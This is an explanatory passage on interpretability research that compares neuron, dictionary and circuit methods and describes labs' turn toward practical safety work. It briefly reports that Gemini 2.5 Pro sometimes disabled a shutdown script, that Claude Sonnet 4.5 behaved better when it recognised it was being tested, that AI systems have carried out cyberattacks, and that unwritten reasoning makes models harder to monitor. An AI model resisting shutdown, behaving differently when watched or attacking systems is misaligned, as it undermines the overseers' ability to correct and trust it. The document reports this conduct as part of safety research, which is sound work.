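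testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the text behind them. Much of the reason for studying a model's internals is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that holds on ordinary documents may fail there. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, glitch tokens (rare tokens that make models behave strangely) and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a reasonable demand, though it applies equally to dictionaries. SAE labels come from the same kind of text, and a dictionary has the added problem that its reconstruction may get worse on inputs unlike its training data.

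*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image model, and finds that explanations based on neurons capture less of what the network does and are harder to understand. AlexNet's representations are spread over many neurons. Cammarata blames InceptionV1's messy late layers on its architecture. AlexNet's architecture might similarly explain its spread-out representations, but testing this would require the same kind of retraining experiment.

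### What dictionaries still offer

The case for neurons applies only inside the MLP. The residual stream and attention outputs have no privileged basis, so researchers who want nameable units there still have to learn them. MLP neurons can show what each layer adds to the residual stream, but an attention head takes the whole stream as input. Kamath and colleagues, for example, needed residual-stream features to explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

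A single dictionary feature can also capture what a model spreads over many neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily, and that neurons need grouping and better descriptions. Someone then has to choose the groups, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they grouped transcoder features. Transcoders also provide direct links between features, and these links don't change with the input.

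For a circuit made of MLP computations, neurons are now a baseline that any new dictionary should have to beat. They are exact, they don't change with a random seed, and they are available at every training checkpoint without extra training.

### Training a model with readable units

Researchers can also change the model so that its own units are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI researchers published in November 2025, trains small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

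The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with everything else held at its average. The nodes were individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to single coordinates of the residual stream, and each edge was one nonzero weight. When sparse and ordinary models had the same general prediction loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

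The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The whole mechanism fits in a small diagram, so no step depends on an error node or on an approximate replacement for a layer.

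Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the average should fall in a long nested list, and the model should wrongly predict a single bracket. The researchers had not yet seen this mistake, but when they tested for it, the full sparse model made it, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

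Sparse training is extremely inefficient, and the researchers don't expect such models to match the most capable ones. They also had not yet found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To explain an existing model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" at every layer that translate activations between the two in both directions. The results were preliminary. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own activations, so the explanation still depends on how accurately a learned dictionary translates between the two models.

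## How do the two kinds of research work in practice?

A circuit project usually starts with a behaviour someone has already noticed. The researcher guesses what the behaviour might depend on, writes paired inputs that differ in that respect, and patches activations from one input into the model's run on the other. This mainly takes the researcher's time, and the computation has to be redone for each new behaviour. The result is a claim about one behaviour on inputs like those in the pairs.

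A dictionary project starts with a model and a large sample of text, and needs no hypothesis. Most of the work comes before the first result. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, jointly reviewed this research on the website Neuronpedia. They report that storing the activations of every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers keep a small buffer and refill it during training. Anyone with the finished dictionary can then use it to study many questions about the same model, including people who had no part in training it.

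In the review's opening essay, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe probes and patching as ways to test hypotheses and SAEs as a way to generate them. They compare generating hypotheses to the cataloguing of finch beaks that preceded the theory of evolution. They also count attribution graphs, which describe circuits, as hypothesis generators, so their division doesn't quite match the one between dictionary and circuit research.

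### One question, three workflows

The results in the following example are invented. A company uses a small open model to screen requests and wants to know why the model flags "How do I kill a Python process?" as harmful.

It makes sense to start with the explanation that is easiest to test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a real case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside it. For the Python request, the equivalent is to add a sentence explaining that a process is a running program. Suppose the model still flags the request.

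A circuit researcher could then proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model to answer "harmful" or "harmless", and use the logit difference between the two words as the output measure.
2. Write a hundred pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "kill" and "stop", and have equal numbers of tokens. Keep the pairs on which the verdict changes.
3. Estimate the indirect effect of every attention head and MLP block with attribution patching, then patch the top-ranked ones for real.
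4. Trace the connections between them with path patching, and measure the circuit's faithfulness and completeness on new pairs.

Suppose this leads to a head that copies something from "kill" to the end of the request. Because every pair contrasts "kill" with a milder word, the search can find only what depends on that contrast. The model might flag "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?" for another reason, which the circuit's scores would not show. Ablating the head on wrongly flagged requests that don't contain "kill" would reveal this.

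The researcher also doesn't yet know what information the head carries. One test is to copy its output from the run on "How do I poison my neighbour?" into the run on the "stop" request. If the verdict changes to "harmful", the head carries something more general than the word "kill".

Someone with a dictionary would start from the model's mistakes in general:

1. Download a public SAE for the model, or train one if none exists.
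2. Run it on several hundred harmless requests, half of which the model wrongly flags.
3. Rank the features by how much their average activity differs between the two halves, and read the labels and top passages of the first fifty.

Suppose a "violent crime" feature comes first and a feature for very short questions comes second. Nobody had thought of length, so the second feature is a useful lead. But either feature could accompany the mistake without contributing to it. Ablating each one on flagged requests would help show whether it contributes. The second feature might also reflect how the company collected its examples, if the flagged requests came from a source with shorter questions. Matching the two halves for length and source would show whether the difference remains.

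Researchers can also check whether the SAE was necessary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. A related post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, reports that apparent gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. In the example, a reasonable baseline would be a list of the words most overrepresented in flagged requests. If "kill", "shoot" and "execute" top that list, the violence feature has added little.

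A combined workflow uses the dictionary to decide which pairs to write:

1. Treat the top features as hypotheses and write pairs for each, such as "kill" and "stop" for violence, and a short and a long version of the same request for length.
2. Estimate each feature's effect on the verdict from gradients, keeping the error nodes. If public transcoders exist for the model, also generate attribution graphs for a few requests.
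3. Ablate the most influential features in the original model on new requests, including some that really are harmful.

The last step includes harmful requests because an ablation can appear to succeed when it hasn't. If it makes the model accept both the Python question and the poison question, the researcher has probably damaged the model's ability to recognise harm rather than isolated the mistake.

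The combined workflow can also fail if most of the effect passes through error nodes or depends on the particular dictionary. The researcher should therefore report how much of the effect passes through error nodes and repeat the analysis with another SAE or with MLP neurons. The joint review also warns that an attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general. Similarly, comparing graphs for several wrongly flagged requests would show whether they share a mechanism.

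### Shared tools

For some models, public resources have removed most of the up-front work. In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library for generating attribution graphs and testing them by changing feature values. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship programme wrote the library, and Decode Research built the interface on Neuronpedia. Users can generate graphs there without installing anything, and they had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint review. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a separate library called Attribute.

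PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists the models for which transcoders are available:

| Model family | Sizes | Type of transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |

The Gemma 2 2B tutorial runs on a free online GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. However, the largest model on the list has 27 billion parameters, and the list includes no leading commercial models. Researchers outside the major laboratories therefore have to hope that what they learn from small open models also applies to leading commercial ones.

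Circuit-tracer runs on either TransformerLens or NNsight, two general libraries for reading and overwriting a model's activations. Researchers can also use both libraries for ordinary activation patching, without a dictionary. TransformerLens is the default because it is faster and uses less memory, while NNsight supports most models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The main public collections of SAEs include DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope. On Neuronpedia, users can also change the features of Gemma 2 2B and see the effect. The site hosts a demonstration of the J++ lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens that Anthropic published in October 2026 along with code and ready-made lenses.

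The joint review recommends that researchers who train their own transcoders rely partly on making the dictionary sparse and partly on pruning the graph afterwards. In its experiments on GPT-2, transcoders worked best when they had roughly five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wanted in the final graph.

### Why Google DeepMind stepped back from SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets. The test set included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the classifiers had not seen, and harmless requests that look harmful. One kind of classifier, a linear probe, used the whole activation at layer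 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The others used one or a few SAE features.

The researchers expected the SAE classifiers to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar data, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Instead, SAE classifiers with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, while the linear probe was nearly perfect on both. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data only narrowed the gap. The researchers also used the SAEs to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences, which probably helped the linear probe too.

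The linear probe was almost perfect, so the SAEs had little room to beat it, but Smith and colleagues would have counted even a close result as encouraging. Based on this experiment and other groups' disappointing results for SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning, they decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

Sam Marks, first author on the sparse feature circuits paper, disagreed with part of this interpretation. Marks thought that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better, so the experiment mainly tested whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier. Marks suggested that a fairer test would let a person decide which features the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. Marks also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't explain anything about the model, so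 its success would count against the need for interpretability in general rather than against SAEs in particular.

The two sides also differ over where interpretability is most useful. Marks attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and more to cases where people know about a problem but have no labelled data that isolates it, such as separating what a model believes from what it thinks the user believes. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The company in the example has labels for the model's mistakes but not for their cause, so DeepMind's result is weak evidence about whether an SAE would help it.

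### The turn to practical tasks

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI. They recommend that researchers choose a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks the real goal, and try simple methods such as prompting and probing before complicated ones. For open-ended exploration, they suggest checking after about two weeks whether the work is making progress.

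Their own SAE research was one reason for the change. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but later found it hard to say what a lower reconstruction error meant for any use of SAEs. Another reason was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on existing tests because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features worked no better than the simple vector.

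Nanda and colleagues still recommend SAEs for discovery when there is no clear hypothesis, citing cases in which SAEs revealed a model's hidden goal or signs of planning. A purpose-built dataset usually works better once the target is known. They also say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. Although DeepMind had made SAE research a lower priority, it still released public SAEs in the same month, in its Gemma Scope 2 collection.

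Anthropic described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. The team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than its earlier models. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have taken harmful actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and researchers need to find out why.

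*深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), an account of the update on the Chinese news site 新浪网, reports that Anthropic doesn't yet consider monitoring of internal activations reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but uses it to catch problems that other methods might miss. It also reports early progress in using AI agents to find the model components behind unwanted behaviour, which is close to the original purpose of circuit analysis.

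Anthropic has also continued its dictionary research. In May 2026, it reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will be useful for steering, and in June its fellows presented a new variant, turn-averaged SAEs. For its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, however, the company used a different kind of autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit, some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested although it hadn't said so. As with an SAE, the training rewards only reconstruction, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

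### The case for full explanation

The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that practical tests favour the wrong work, because interpretability methods require the extra step of looking inside a model but have to compete with methods that don't. Researchers then keep whatever scored well on the task, even if it explained little. The essay criticises natural language autoencoders on these grounds, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the describing model can describe thoughts that the original model never had.

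A commenter on DeepMind's December post argued more generally for basic science, saying that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and might not have tried if they had been required to show results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and want part of the field to pursue it. But they think it already attracts more researchers than its value justifies, because many people enjoy it most. Members of their team disagree about the right balance.

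Cammarata's reason to continue is different: full explanation may be easier than it seemed. If most neurons are understandable as they are, AI agents can run experiments directly on the network at scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

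How complete an explanation must be depends partly on the safety claim it is meant to support. Marks expects that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should already be useful, and the audits give this view some support. An investigator can often find the cause of one bad action without understanding the rest of the model. Guaranteeing that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive would require a far more complete explanation, which neither laboratory expects to have soon.
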